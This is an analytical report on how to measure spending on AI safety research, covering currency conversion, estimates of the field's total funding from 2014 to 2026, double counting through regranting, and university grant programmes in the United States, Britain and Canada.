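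Local household prices are also a poor guide to what an institute pays. The *Frascati Manual* notes that public-sector agreements often fix university researchers' pay. If rents in Oxford rise and the university's salary scale doesn't, researchers become poorer, but a year of their time costs the institute the same. Expensive housing affects the institute indirectly, when good candidates turn down its jobs or it has to offer more than the usual grade. Actual pay and benefits at the two universities would therefore be more useful than a city price index.

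### Cloud computing at world prices

Many AI safety researchers rent computing from American companies that charge similar prices everywhere. Lower prices for local services in Britain don't let a British group buy more computing, so the market exchange rate is the right one for converting this part of the budget. According to Dougherty and colleagues, some early studies of research costs treated materials the same way. Freeman and Young, for instance, assumed in 1965 that the exchange rate gave the correct price for materials and capital goods.

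Suppose a British group spent £1 million in 2021, including £300,000 on cloud computing. Converting everything at PPP gives $1.46 million. Converting only the other £700,000 at PPP gives $1.02 million, and the computing adds $0.41 million at the market rate, for a total of $1.43 million, a correction of less than 2%. Even if the group had spent everything on computing, PPP would have overstated its budget by only 6%, the gap between the two rates that year.

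The objection is much stronger for countries where purchasing power parity (PPP) and market exchange rates are far apart. In the OECD's comparison for 2024, the dollar value of Chinese research spending was twice as high at PPP as at market rates. If a Chinese university paid $100,000 for computing at world prices, it would appear as about $200,000 after conversion at PPP.

Adjusting computing budgets for general inflation can be misleading, because a processor-hour in 2021 could do far more than one in 2015. If a group's computing budget stayed constant in cash terms, the GDP deflator can make it look like a cut even though the group could run larger experiments than before. The *Frascati Manual* says it is unclear how well general price indices reflect the cost of research equipment, even for ordinary instruments. A group that depends on computing should report the type of processor and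 the number of hours used, as well as the amount spent.

### How to report a converted figure

1. Give the original sum and currency, the accounting year, and whether it is a budget or expenditure.
2. Check the currency sign against a second document, such as the previous year's report.
3. Choose the converter that fits the question: the market rate for a donor's cost, PPP for general purchasing power, or a pay comparison for staff time.
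4. Use an average rate for spending over a year and a spot rate for a single payment or a balance.
5. To follow an institute's real spending over several years, adjust for inflation in the currency it spends, then convert every year at the same rate.
6. State the rate, its source, the price index and the base year.
7. Convert large computing bills separately at the market rate.
8. Round the result, and don't rank two institutes if another reasonable rate would reverse their order.

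For GPI, this note would be enough: "GPI spent £1.0 million in the university year 2020-21, or about $1.33 million at $1.33 to the pound, the mean of the Federal Reserve's yearly averages for 2020 and 2021. These figures are not adjusted for inflation."

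## Attempts to add up the whole field's spending

Few institutes publish accounts, but several people have tried to estimate total spending on AI safety. Their totals range from $1.75 million for 2014 to about $1.85 billion expected for 2026. The totals differ partly because the field has grown, but also because some count expenditure while others count awards or forecasts, and because the estimates use different definitions of AI safety.

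### Farquhar's count for 2014 to 2017

Seb Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) is an early attempt. CEA, the Centre for Effective Altruism, published his full table, shown here in millions of dollars with the smallest categories combined:

| Type of work | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research, academic | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
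| Technical research, companies | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical research, non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics, outreach and rationality training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | at least 1.26 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |

Farquhar tried to count money in the year researchers did the work. For the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants, he assumed every recipient spent nothing in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the other 32% later. A $300,000 grant would therefore add $111,000 to the total for 2016 and $93,000 to that for 2017. He based these percentages on combined data for all the grants, so they may be badly wrong for any one group.

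He included projects that described themselves as AI safety, or that people in the field described that way. If an organisation also did other work, he estimated the AI share from its list of projects. He left out computer scientists who worked on related problems for other reasons, such as making systems easier to verify or audit, and people who worked on near-term AI policy.

The "academic" row is easy to misread because it covers only technical research. Farquhar classified FHI's spending as strategy, although FHI was part of Oxford. In 2014 almost all AI safety work took place at FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so nearly all of the $0.80 million for strategy must have been FHI's. The academic row for that year is zero, even though a university institute accounted for about 46% of the spending.

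Universities accounted for 19% of total spending in 2016 if only the academic row is counted, and 44%, or $2.9 million, if all strategy and ethics spending also took place at universities. The true share is probably closer to 44%, because the only large strategy centre, FHI, was at Oxford. However, Farquhar's text puts the growth in strategy spending in 2016 at about 20%, while the table implies 61%. With 20% growth, strategy spending would have been about $1.1 million instead of $1.5 million.

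The forecast for 2017 also has two values, $9.09 million in the table and $10.5 million in the text. Farquhar had no 2017 figures for the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran rationality training, so he left it out of the table but assumed $1 million for it in his charts. Adding that $1 million to the table's total still leaves about $0.4 million of the difference unexplained. Farquhar made the forecast in February 2017 and called his data for that year a very loose guess. Later writers have mostly quoted the $9 million, sometimes as an estimate of what the field spent in 2017 rather than as a forecast.

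### Adding up awards instead

An overview of AI safety funding, published in July 2023 and updated in January 2025, uses donors' grant databases and counts each grant in full in the year it was awarded. It covers only work on risks from advanced AI, not subjects such as privacy, fairness and unemployment.

A reader of the overview posted yearly totals that seem to cover Open Philanthropy alone, since the 2015 figure is exactly the $1,186,000 it gave the Future of Life Institute. They show how much the choice of year matters:

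| Year | Open Philanthropy's awards | Farquhar's total spending for the field |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.2m | $3.3m |
| 2016 | $6.56m | $6.56m |
| 2017 | $43.2m | $9.1m (forecast) |
| 2018 | $4.3m | – |
| 2019 | $63.8m | – |
| 2020 | $19.6m | – |
| 2021 | $90.8m | – |
| 2022 | $118.7m | – |

The two totals for 2016 match by coincidence, as they count almost entirely different money. CHAI's launch award made up 85% of Open Philanthropy's total. CHAI had only just opened, so little of the award could have been in Farquhar's figure, which covers spending by companies, FHI and other existing groups.

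The total awarded by the field's main donor fell by 90% in 2018 and then rose fifteenfold in 2019. Most of the 2019 figure was probably the $55 million founding award for the centre at Georgetown University. The number of people working in the field did not change nearly as sharply.

The same reader tried to even out these jumps with a weighted average. Each year's smoothed figure is 57% of that year's awards, 29% of the previous year's smoothed figure and 14% of the one before that. This raises the 2018 figure from $4.3 million to $10.4 million and lowers the 2019 figure from $63.8 million to $43.1 million. But it still puts more than half of a five-year award in the first year, when a new centre usually spends the least. Farquhar's spending schedule is a better method, though it requires knowing how long each grant lasts.

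For 2024, the overview's author arrived at a total of $111.2 million:

| Source | AI safety funding in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $63.6m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $13.2m |
| US National Science Foundation (NSF) | $10.0m |
| OpenAI's grants for outside researchers | $9.9m |
| Future of Life Institute | $5.0m |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4.0m |
| AI Safety Fund, set up by AI companies | $3.0m |
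| Manifund and others | $2.5m |
| Total | $111.2m |

Another reader had earlier projected $189 million for 2024. About $50 million of the difference comes from the projection's wider scope, which included $30 million for companies' own safety teams and $20 million for a British government taskforce. Another $25 million comes from a guess that the Future of Life Institute would give away $30 million instead of $5 million.

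The $111.2 million is probably too low even for the donors it covers. The overview counts $19.9 million of SFF grants for all causes in 2024, including $13.2 million for AI safety. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide to donors, cites SFF's own total of $41 million for the same year. SFF's figure may include gifts outside its main grant rounds, which the overview may have missed.

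### The overview's estimate for universities

The overview estimated the academic contribution at about $1 million a year, within a range of $220,000 to $64 million. Including the NSF's grant programme raised the estimate for 2023 to $11 million.

These figures cover only research that the field's usual donors don't pay for, so they understate how much AI safety research universities do. For example, CHAI's 2021 award of more than $11 million counts under Open Philanthropy, although the research takes place at Berkeley. The $1 million figure for academic spending therefore excludes it.

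The $11 million estimate for 2023 also breaks the author's own rule because it includes money from Open Philanthropy, which supplied $5 million of the NSF's $20 million over two years, an average of $2.5 million a year. Without that money, the estimate is about $8.5 million. The 2024 table also includes the NSF's full $10 million, so it may count Open Philanthropy's contribution twice.

The top of the $220,000 to $64 million range is about 290 times the bottom, mainly because the two figures cover different groups of academics. The lower figure includes only those connected with effective altruism, while the higher one adds others whose work might be relevant. Better grant data wouldn't narrow the range much unless people first agreed on whose research to count.

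### Broad and narrow definitions

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, discuss a simple definition under which a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They argue that this definition conflicts with how many AI safety researchers and organisations talk about their work. For example, it would include a project to stop a hiring program discriminating against women, which the overview would leave out.

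Gavin Leech's *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) broadens the field in another way, by counting anything that helps solve the problem of controlling very advanced AI, regardless of the researcher's aim.

Four kinds of university research show how differently the three estimates treat the word "academic":

| University research | Farquhar's academic row | The overview's academic estimate | Leech's academic estimate |
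|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, paid for by Open Philanthropy | Included | Excluded, counted under the donor | Excluded, counted with the safety community |
| AI strategy at FHI | Excluded, counted under strategy | Excluded, counted under the donor | Excluded, counted with the safety community |
| Technical AI safety, paid for by a government | Included | Included | Depends on whether the group belongs to the safety community |
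| Reliability research with no AI safety aim | Excluded | Only towards the top of the range | Included at a discount |

Leech groups FHI, CHAI and the companies' safety teams as the safety community, and estimates that perhaps a third of its work takes place at universities. His estimate for academia leaves out that third to avoid counting it twice, so it omits the university groups most clearly devoted to AI safety.

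### Leech's calculation

Leech starts with an estimate that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists work on AI. He then estimates the share of their work that is relevant to controlling advanced AI:

*SR* = (*C* × *CS* × *SL*) + (*S* × *SL*)

*SR* is the relevant share of all academic AI research. *C* is the share aimed at making AI more capable, and *CS* is the part of *C* that also helps make current systems safe. *S* is the share aimed directly at the safety of current systems, and *SL* is the part of *S* that also helps with advanced AI.

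Multiplying the number of academics by *SR* gives the number of relevant researchers. Leech then discounts the result by 80%, assuming that research on a neighbouring problem is worth a fifth as much as research aimed at advanced AI. Even so, he concludes that academics could contribute about as much as the safety community.

The following invented values show how the calculation works. Suppose there are 90,000 academics, 80% of their work is on capabilities, 5% of that also helps short-term safety, 2% of all academic AI research is on short-term safety, and 10% of short-term safety research helps with advanced AI:

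*SR* = (0.80 × 0.05 × 0.10) + (0.02 × 0.10) = 0.006

That makes 540 relevant academics, or the equivalent of 108 dedicated AI safety researchers after the 80% discount. For comparison, Leech cites a review of 2019 that covered about 110 AI researchers, most of them in or close to the safety community. With these values, academia and the safety community contribute about equally.

The next table shows the result after the discount when one assumption is changed at a time. The range for the number of academics is from Leech, and the range for the discount is from one of the replies to Leech. The other ranges are illustrative.

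| Assumption | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of academics | 84,000 | 101 | 103,000 | 124 |
| Short-term safety research (*S*) | 1% | 90 | 5% | 162 |
| Capability research that helps short-term safety (*CS*) | 1% | 50 | 20% | 324 |
| Short-term safety research that helps with advanced AI (*SL*) | 1% | 11 | 50% | 540 |
| Discount for a different aim | 10% | 486 | 98% | 11 |

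The result depends mostly on *SL* and the discount, neither of which anybody has measured, and hardly at all on the number of academics. *SL* appears in both terms, so the formula can be written as *SR* = *SL* × (*C* × *CS* + *S*), and halving *SL* halves the result. Leech accepts that if short-term and long-term safety are two separate problems, the academic contribution falls almost to zero.

The same assumptions explain most of the gap between Leech and the overview. If each academic costs $100,000 a year (an invented figure), 540 people cost $54 million, close to the top of the overview's range. If *SL* is 1% instead of 10%, there are 54 relevant academics, worth $1.1 million after the discount, almost exactly the overview's best guess.

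The discounted sum no longer measures spending, because universities still pay all 540 people in full, even if their work is worth as much to AI safety as that of 108 dedicated researchers. It can help a donor judge how neglected the field is, but adding it to a table of actual spending would combine amounts paid with a judgment of what the work is worth.

### Objections to Leech's estimate

One reader thought the discount should be much larger, because the central problems need people who are deliberately trying to solve them. The reader guessed that the safety community does about 70% of the valuable work, which leaves 30% for academics. If the community has 110 researchers, the academics' share is equivalent to the work of 47 more. With 540 relevant academics, that implies a discount of about 91%.

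Leech's examples partly support this objection. He lists nine academic contributions over about two decades, including adversarial training, in which developers train a system on inputs designed to fool it. He also names two pieces of work by the safety community from 2019 alone that seem more significant than those nine. Leech replied that he had listed what he happened to know and hadn't searched systematically.

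Another reader, Ben Todd, agreed with Leech's main point but noted that most problems benefit from research with other aims. For instance, biomedical researchers help slow ageing, even if few of them study it directly. Counting this kind of help only for AI safety would unfairly make it look better funded than other causes.

Other readers pointed out that academic AI research may also speed up the development of dangerous systems, which the formula does not account for. The research's net contribution could therefore be smaller than any of these calculations suggest, or even negative.

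Leech later wrote that he thought the argument was sound but the numbers were wrong. That seems fair, because the argument gives good reason to believe that narrow totals leave out some useful university research, but it isn't enough to reliably estimate what that research costs.

### Totals for 2025 and 2026

The newest totals come from Manifund, an online platform through which donors fund projects. Its bulletin, last updated on 1 November 2026, lists what each donor gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. Manifund doesn't add up the columns, but the sums are about $566 million and $1.85 billion:

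| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100m |
| SFF | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | about $15m | $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |
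| Four smaller funders | $7m | $33m |
| Total | $566m | $1,852m |

Over half of each total comes from Coefficient Giving, so its figures affect the totals most. Manifund counted $409 million for 2025 by adding the $324 million that one Coefficient Giving fund awarded for AI to the $85 million that another awarded for global catastrophic risks more generally. Coefficient Giving reported $351 million for technical AI safety, security and building the field. The field's total for 2025 varies by up to $85 million depending on whether it includes $324 million, $351 million or $409 million from Coefficient Giving.

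The overview's figure for Open Philanthropy in 2024 was $63.6 million. The lowest figure for 2025 is five times that, so a change of definition alone is unlikely to explain the increase.

The $1 billion for 2026 is a plan, and Manifund describes it as money for catastrophic risks, which may include some unrelated to AI. By the time of the bulletin, the two funds had listed $287 million of grants for 2026. Coefficient Giving had also announced at least $240 million not shown in its database, including $160 million for an organisation called Resolution and more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years. Together these come to a little over half of the $1 billion.

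Forecasts for the smaller donors have also changed quickly. The bulletin's summer 2026 edition used a running total on Longview's website, which had risen from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. It doubled that increase to forecast about $350 million for the year. The November edition instead forecasts $200 million, based on a target in recruitment material that Longview has since removed.

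Even Longview's giving in 2025 is uncertain. Longview reported in one post that it directed over $50 million that year to work on nuclear and AI risks. A staff member later gave a figure of over $60 million, and a job advert gave one of over $75 million for all causes. The first figure may date from before the year ended.

The $250 million figure for the OpenAI Foundation is also a guess. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants to make society more resilient to AI, but by November it hadn't published a list of them.

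SFF poses the opposite problem, because its grants are public but not all for AI. It recommended $34.3 million in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorts the 89 recipients by cause, using their websites, and assigns about 86% of the money, or about $29.5 million, to AI. Using SFF's whole budget therefore overstates its AI funding by about $5 million.

### Double counting through regranting

In regranting, one funder gives money to another, which chooses the final recipients. Suppose a donor gives $1 million to a fund, the fund passes it to an online platform, and the platform gives it to a university laboratory. Each of the three can truthfully report $1 million of grants, but adding their figures gives $3 million for research that costs $1 million.

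The solution is to subtract transfers between funders on the same list:

Net total = sum of all funders' grants − grants from one listed funder to another

The overview's figure for the Long-Term Future Fund excludes Open Philanthropy's grants to it, which were $3.1 million in 2023, to avoid counting them twice. Farquhar counted a research centre at FHI once, under FHI, although its money had come from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy through the Future of Life Institute. He warned that he might have missed other cases.

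Manifund acknowledges that some money appears in more than one row of its bulletin, but doesn't expect this to change the overall picture much. The largest overlaps it describes for 2026 are:

| Money | Rows where it may appear | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz's contribution to SFF | Coefficient Giving, SFF | $29m |
| Grants by BlueDot Impact, a training organisation | Coefficient Giving, BlueDot Impact | up to $11m |
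| Moskovitz's contribution to Lightcone Commons | Coefficient Giving, Lightcone Commons | about $5m |
| AISTOF's grants through Manifund | AISTOF, Manifund | $2.8m |
| The Long-Term Future Fund's contribution to Lightcone Commons | the fund's successor, Lightcone Commons | about $2m |

Moskovitz is one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, but its $1 billion may not include his contributions to other funds. Even if every overlap is real, together they come to about $50 million, less than 3% of the 2026 total. Longview's forecast changed by three times that amount. Manifund is therefore right about the overall picture, apart from any overlaps that donors haven't disclosed. For example, Longview mostly advises other donors, who may report the same grants as their own.

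Double counting matters much more for a small funder. Manifund had handled $7.05 million in 2026 by the start of November, and 39% of it came from AISTOF. It also gives budgets to experts, called regrantors, who choose which projects to fund. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* puts the total for this programme at $5.1 million across 331 grants, an average of about $15,000. A student or new research group might get most of its income this way, so a careless count could easily double its recorded income.

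Adding totals from different years can also count some money twice, even if each total looks correct. In 2025, Coefficient Giving promised BlueDot Impact $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot made most of its own grants in 2026, so some of the same money could appear in both years' totals.

Recipients' announcements also cause double counting. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments to a non-profit research organisation from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and others. Adding that $30 million to the donors' totals would count it twice.

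### How much goes to universities

The bulletin lists funders, so it doesn't show how much of the $566 million or the $1.85 billion went to universities. Schmidt Sciences is the only donor on the list that mainly funds academic research. Its $10 million is 1.8% of the 2025 total, and its expected $20 million is 1.1% of the 2026 total. Not all of this money is for universities, since Schmidt Sciences also supports FAR.AI.

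The other donors fund universities too, so the true share is probably higher than 1% or 2%. But several of the largest known recipients, such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI, are outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a wider shift of safety research from universities to AI companies and to non-profits that have more money and can move faster.

Manifund's *Trace*, a database of individual grants, is a better place to look because a researcher could search it for universities. It covers about $2.8 billion from more than 700 funders to more than 1,800 recipients since 2003. But AI assigned most of its subject labels, so some may be wrong, and some of its totals for donors that don't publish their grants are guesses. For example, its total for AISTOF is $47 million since 2023, but only 9% of that has been matched to particular grants. The rest might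 include university research, but nobody outside AISTOF can tell how much.

A search by recipient would also miss grants that reach a university group through a separate charity, as some of CHAI's support did. Neither Trace nor the bulletin covers what universities spend from their own funds.

A careful count would therefore start with Coefficient Giving's grants, because each percentage point of its 2025 total is about $4 million. If universities received 5%, they would have got $20 million, twice what Schmidt Sciences gave to AI safety that year, and a 20% share would be $82 million, more than the overview's total for Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants to all recipients in 2024.

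## Grant programmes for university researchers since 2023

Money for universities is easier to trace through calls for proposals than through donors' totals, because the funder usually announces a sum in advance and names the winners afterwards. Since 2023, public bodies in the United States, Britain and Canada have funded AI safety research this way, as have private donors and AI companies.

### The US National Science Foundation

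*Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) is a call for proposals from the US government's National Science Foundation (NSF) on the safety of systems that contain machine learning. NSF offered $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2023 and 2024, if funds were available, and expected to make about nine awards a year. Universities, colleges and non-profit research organisations in the United States could apply.

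"Foundation" projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and "synergy" projects up to $1.5 million over four. NSF planned to make at most five foundation and four synergy awards at each deadline, which would total $10 million if every award were the maximum size.

In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to eleven projects, an average of about $990,000:

| Universities | Subject |
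|---|---|
| Wisconsin-Madison | Detecting inputs unlike a system's training data |
| Princeton | Monitoring robots and self-driving cars, and intervening when necessary |
| Virginia Tech, Berkeley | Power systems during rare events |
| Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Guarantees for systems that learn by trial and error |
| Pennsylvania | Learning by trial and error within precise safety limits |
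| Harvard | Theoretical guarantees for generative AI |
| Illinois Urbana-Champaign, South Carolina | Autonomous systems that adapt to unexpected changes |
| Pennsylvania, Berkeley | Balancing safety against data collection in unfamiliar surroundings |
| Virginia | Stress tests for self-driving software |
| Nebraska-Lincoln, Augusta | Assessing the safety of autonomous systems |
| UCLA, Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Safety of AI programs that generate sequences, such as text |

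Universities and their research institutes received all of this money. NSF's announcement doesn't list the amount for each project, but the limits on project size mean that at least three of the eleven must have been synergy projects. Eleven foundation projects could have received at most $8.8 million, and replacing one with a synergy project adds at most $0.7 million. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) identifies the Pennsylvania-Berkeley project as a foundation project, so it could have received at most $800,000.

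The second round closed to applicants in January 2024. CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* describes an award under the programme that isn't among the first eleven, so NSF probably made awards in that round too. NSF's programme page, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, gives no total but links to the individual awards, so readers can add up the amounts.

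NSF has archived the programme, whose call covered only two years. But universities are probably still spending the money, because a four-year project from the second round could run until 2028.

### Open Philanthropy's share of the NSF money

Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million of the $20 million for grants to researchers. If it funded a quarter of every award, about $2.7 million of the $10.9 million first round came from Open Philanthropy and $8.2 million from the government. NSF named Open Philanthropy as its partner but announced the full amount as its own investment.

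Giving the money through NSF probably also meant it paid for less research, because NSF didn't apply Open Philanthropy's 10% limit on overhead. Under that limit, about $4.5 million of the $5 million would have gone to research, compared with as little as $3.1 million at Berkeley's federal rate.

### Britain's Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and funds research on their safety. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives the fund's size as over £15 million. AISI's partners included Canadian public bodies, the AI company Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business AWS, and Schmidt Sciences.

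*The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) allowed people employed by universities, research bodies, non-profits or companies to apply from any country. Doctoral students could lead an application only if their university employed them. Universities and non-profits could receive grants, while companies might receive venture capital in exchange for shares. Such investments shouldn't count as university funding, even if the company is a university spin-off.

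In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the first 60 grants from its alignment research fund. AISI had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It funded fewer than 8% of all applications and 59% of those it shortlisted. New partners added £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, bringing the fund to £27 million.

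The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) may not have awarded all £27 million. In February, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* described the money as "available" and announced a second round for that summer. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* described over £27 million as already awarded. AISI also thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

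The average grant was £450,000 if AISI awarded all £27 million to 60 projects, or £333,000 if it kept £7 million for the second round. Either is plausible, because grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. AISI's later description is probably better evidence, but whoever updated the website may have reused the headline figure. Only the individual award amounts could show which average is correct.

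A confirmed award is a poor guide to how much a university has spent so far. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones. If a university won £450,000 for eighteen months of work starting in March 2026 and spent it evenly, it would have spent £200,000 by the end of October but received only £175,000, because October's payment would not have arrived.

AISI covers all eligible costs, while the research councils cover 80%. But AISI restricts overhead to shared costs that directly support the project, and it doesn't pay for equipment meant mainly for use after the project ends. A £450,000 award from AISI may therefore pay for a different amount of research than a research council award of the same size.

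AISI names the winners but gives no total for universities. The winners include researchers at Stanford, a team led by economists at Yale and MIT, and LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The ELLIS Institute (2026), a research institute in Tübingen, Germany, reports a grant that pays five full-time researchers for two years. The university share therefore depends partly on whether independent research institutes count as universities.

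### Canada's research programme

CIFAR, a research organisation based in Toronto, runs the research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. It also funds four university projects in the Alignment Project, two in Toronto and two in Alberta. Each project receives $165,000 for one year, presumably in Canadian dollars, and possibly funding for a second year, according to Brooks (2026) in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*.

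The four projects cost C$660,000 in the first year, and extending all of them for a second would bring the total to C$1.32 million. The headline figure of $1 million leaves C$340,000 after the first year, enough to extend two projects. CIFAR may expect some to end after a year, or it may plan to find more money.

Estimating the university share by counting grants is risky. If these projects are among AISI's 60, they make up 7% of the projects, but their first-year grants total around £360,000 (at about C$1.85 to the pound), or 1.3% of £27 million.

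The four projects brought the Canadian programme's total to sixteen. If AISI included CIFAR's contribution in the Alignment Project's £27 million, adding the Canadian programme's budget to that sum would count the contribution twice.

### Smaller British grants

AISI's first grant scheme funded research on protecting society and infrastructure, such as hospitals and financial markets, from AI risks. Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research* reports that the government promised "up to £8.5m" for the scheme at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

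The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later chose twenty projects from over 300 applications by universities, businesses and non-profits. Its *Strengthening AI resilience* describes the awards as seed grants of up to £200,000 each, so together they are worth at most £4 million, or 47% of the promised maximum of £8.5 million. AISI has called this round "Phase 1", so it may have meant to spend the rest later. Until it does, a list that includes the full £8.5 million overstates the awards by at least £4.5 million.

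In March 2025, AISI opened a second scheme, the Challenge Fund, to universities and non-profits in Britain and abroad. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* lists awards of £50,000 to £200,000 per project but no total for the fund. The fund's subjects include cyberattacks, the misuse of AI and ways to stop people bypassing a system's safeguards.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest British sum comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious, high-risk research. Its Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million in funding (ARIA, 2025). ARIA wanted researchers to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that uses mathematical proofs and a model of the world to check whether another AI system's actions are safe.

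ARIA divided the work into three technical areas: mathematical languages and software, machine learning, and applications. It funds theory research at several universities, including Manchester, Kent and Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia. ARIA lists these projects by title, researcher and university, but does not say how much each received.

In 2025 ARIA invited a single team to lead the second phase of the machine learning work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025), a listing on a site for grant seekers, puts the budget for that phase at £18 million, or 31% of the £59 million. Late in 2025 ARIA moved away from its original plan for machine learning to expand the first area. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* also reports that applications would move mainly towards cybersecurity.

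An analyst who recorded the £18 million when the call opened would therefore have counted a project that ARIA later stopped pursuing in its original form. The money may still fund other parts of the programme, so subtracting it from the £59 million could also be wrong.

ARIA now accepts applications continuously and reviews them every quarter. It expects to fund only a few projects this way and may make no awards in a given quarter. The £59 million is best treated as an upper limit for the programme, and some of the money ARIA has awarded went to recipients outside universities.

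### Private calls

In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in "fast grants" for technical safety research, open to university laboratories, graduate students, non-profits and independent researchers. The overview of AI safety funding updated in January 2025 lists $9.9 million of these grants in 2024, which suggests that OpenAI awarded almost all of the money within about a year.

AI companies and philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund at about the same time. They announced a similar sum, but the fund made grants more slowly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the fund at over $10 million. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The overview counts only $3.0 million from the fund in 2024. A later group of grantees, chosen from more than 100 proposals, included the University of Illinois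 Urbana-Champaign and the University of Toronto, as well as a company and the non-profit SecureBio.

Schmidt Sciences launched a $10 million programme for AI safety and made 27 grants in 2025. If it awarded the full amount, the average grant was about $370,000. The $20 million for 2026 is an estimate, because Schmidt Sciences hadn't published a total for that year's call.

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy opened a much larger call, planning to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety research. That is about a tenth of the $409 million Manifund counted for Open Philanthropy that year. To find out how much went to universities, an outsider would have to identify the call's grants among the 226 that Open Philanthropy's two relevant funds listed for 2025, then look up each recipient.

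### Headline sums that include partners' money

OpenAI provided at least 21% of the Alignment Project's £27 million, which is often described as British government funding. Other companies, foreign governments and private donors also contributed, and AISI hasn't published a breakdown. British taxpayers could have provided much less than the full £27 million.

Two of these partners, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, are also in Manifund's bulletin, and a third, ARIA, has its own programme. If ARIA's contribution came out of the £59 million for Safeguarded AI, adding the two British programmes together would count that money twice.

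Someone who found OpenAI's contribution listed as $7.5 million in one database and £5.6 million in another could easily mistake one gift for two. Gend's *OpenAI Funds Research*, a consultancy's blog post, reports that OpenAI announced the contribution as $7.5 million. The British figure of £5.6 million implies a rate of $1.34 to the pound, close to the rate Transformer used when it converted the original £15 million to $20 million.

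After subtracting the transfer between funders, Open Philanthropy's share of NSF's two rounds is $5 million and NSF's is up to $15 million. Outsiders cannot yet divide the Alignment Project's £27 million by funder, because most of the contributions are unpublished.

### Computing credits

When the Alignment Project launched, AWS offered it up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. It isn't clear whether the fund's £15 million included them. In August 2025, AISI told applicants that it had £15 million to distribute to projects and a substantial computing budget, which suggests that the credits were extra. But in February 2026 it described the £27 million as paying for computing as well as people, which suggests that the credits were included.

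If the £27 million includes £5 million of credits, the fund has only £22 million in cash and can pay fewer researchers. The average cash award would then be £367,000 instead of £450,000.

Even when the credits are reported separately, their stated value can be too high, because companies usually value them at list price, while large customers often negotiate discounts. If a laboratory receives credits with a list price of £100,000, and its university could have rented the same machines at a 40% discount, the credits replace £60,000 of spending. If a quarter of the credits also expire unused, they replace only £45,000. Providing the credits may cost the company even less, especially if the machines would otherwise have stood idle.

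Computing credits may be more useful than cash with tight spending rules for a university group that needs thousands of processor-hours for an experiment. But the group can't use them to pay a postdoctoral researcher or buy equipment. Open Philanthropy's grants for computing at Berkeley, by contrast, could pay for machines that a laboratory keeps for years.

Funders could make gifts that combine cash and computing credits comparable by publishing the cash amount separately and reporting the credits in processor-hours. For credits spent on access to companies' models, they could report which model was used and how much text it processed.

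### Programmes broader than AI safety

NSF's call covered problems close to the concerns of AI safety researchers, such as a system competently pursuing an unintended goal, but most of the winning projects studied other problems. Only two of the first eleven, at Harvard and at UCLA with Illinois, were mainly about generative AI. Most of the others concerned robots, vehicles, power systems or general methods for making automatic control safer. Alur (2025) and four co-authors write that the safety of autonomous systems for control and robotics was the catalyst for the programme.

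At the average award, the two generative AI projects cost about $2.0 million. This gives three possible figures for the first round's contribution to research on harm from advanced AI:

- $10.9 million, if everything in the programme counts
- $2.7 million, if only Open Philanthropy's share counts, because it classified its grant under risks from advanced AI
- $2.0 million, if only the projects on generative AI count

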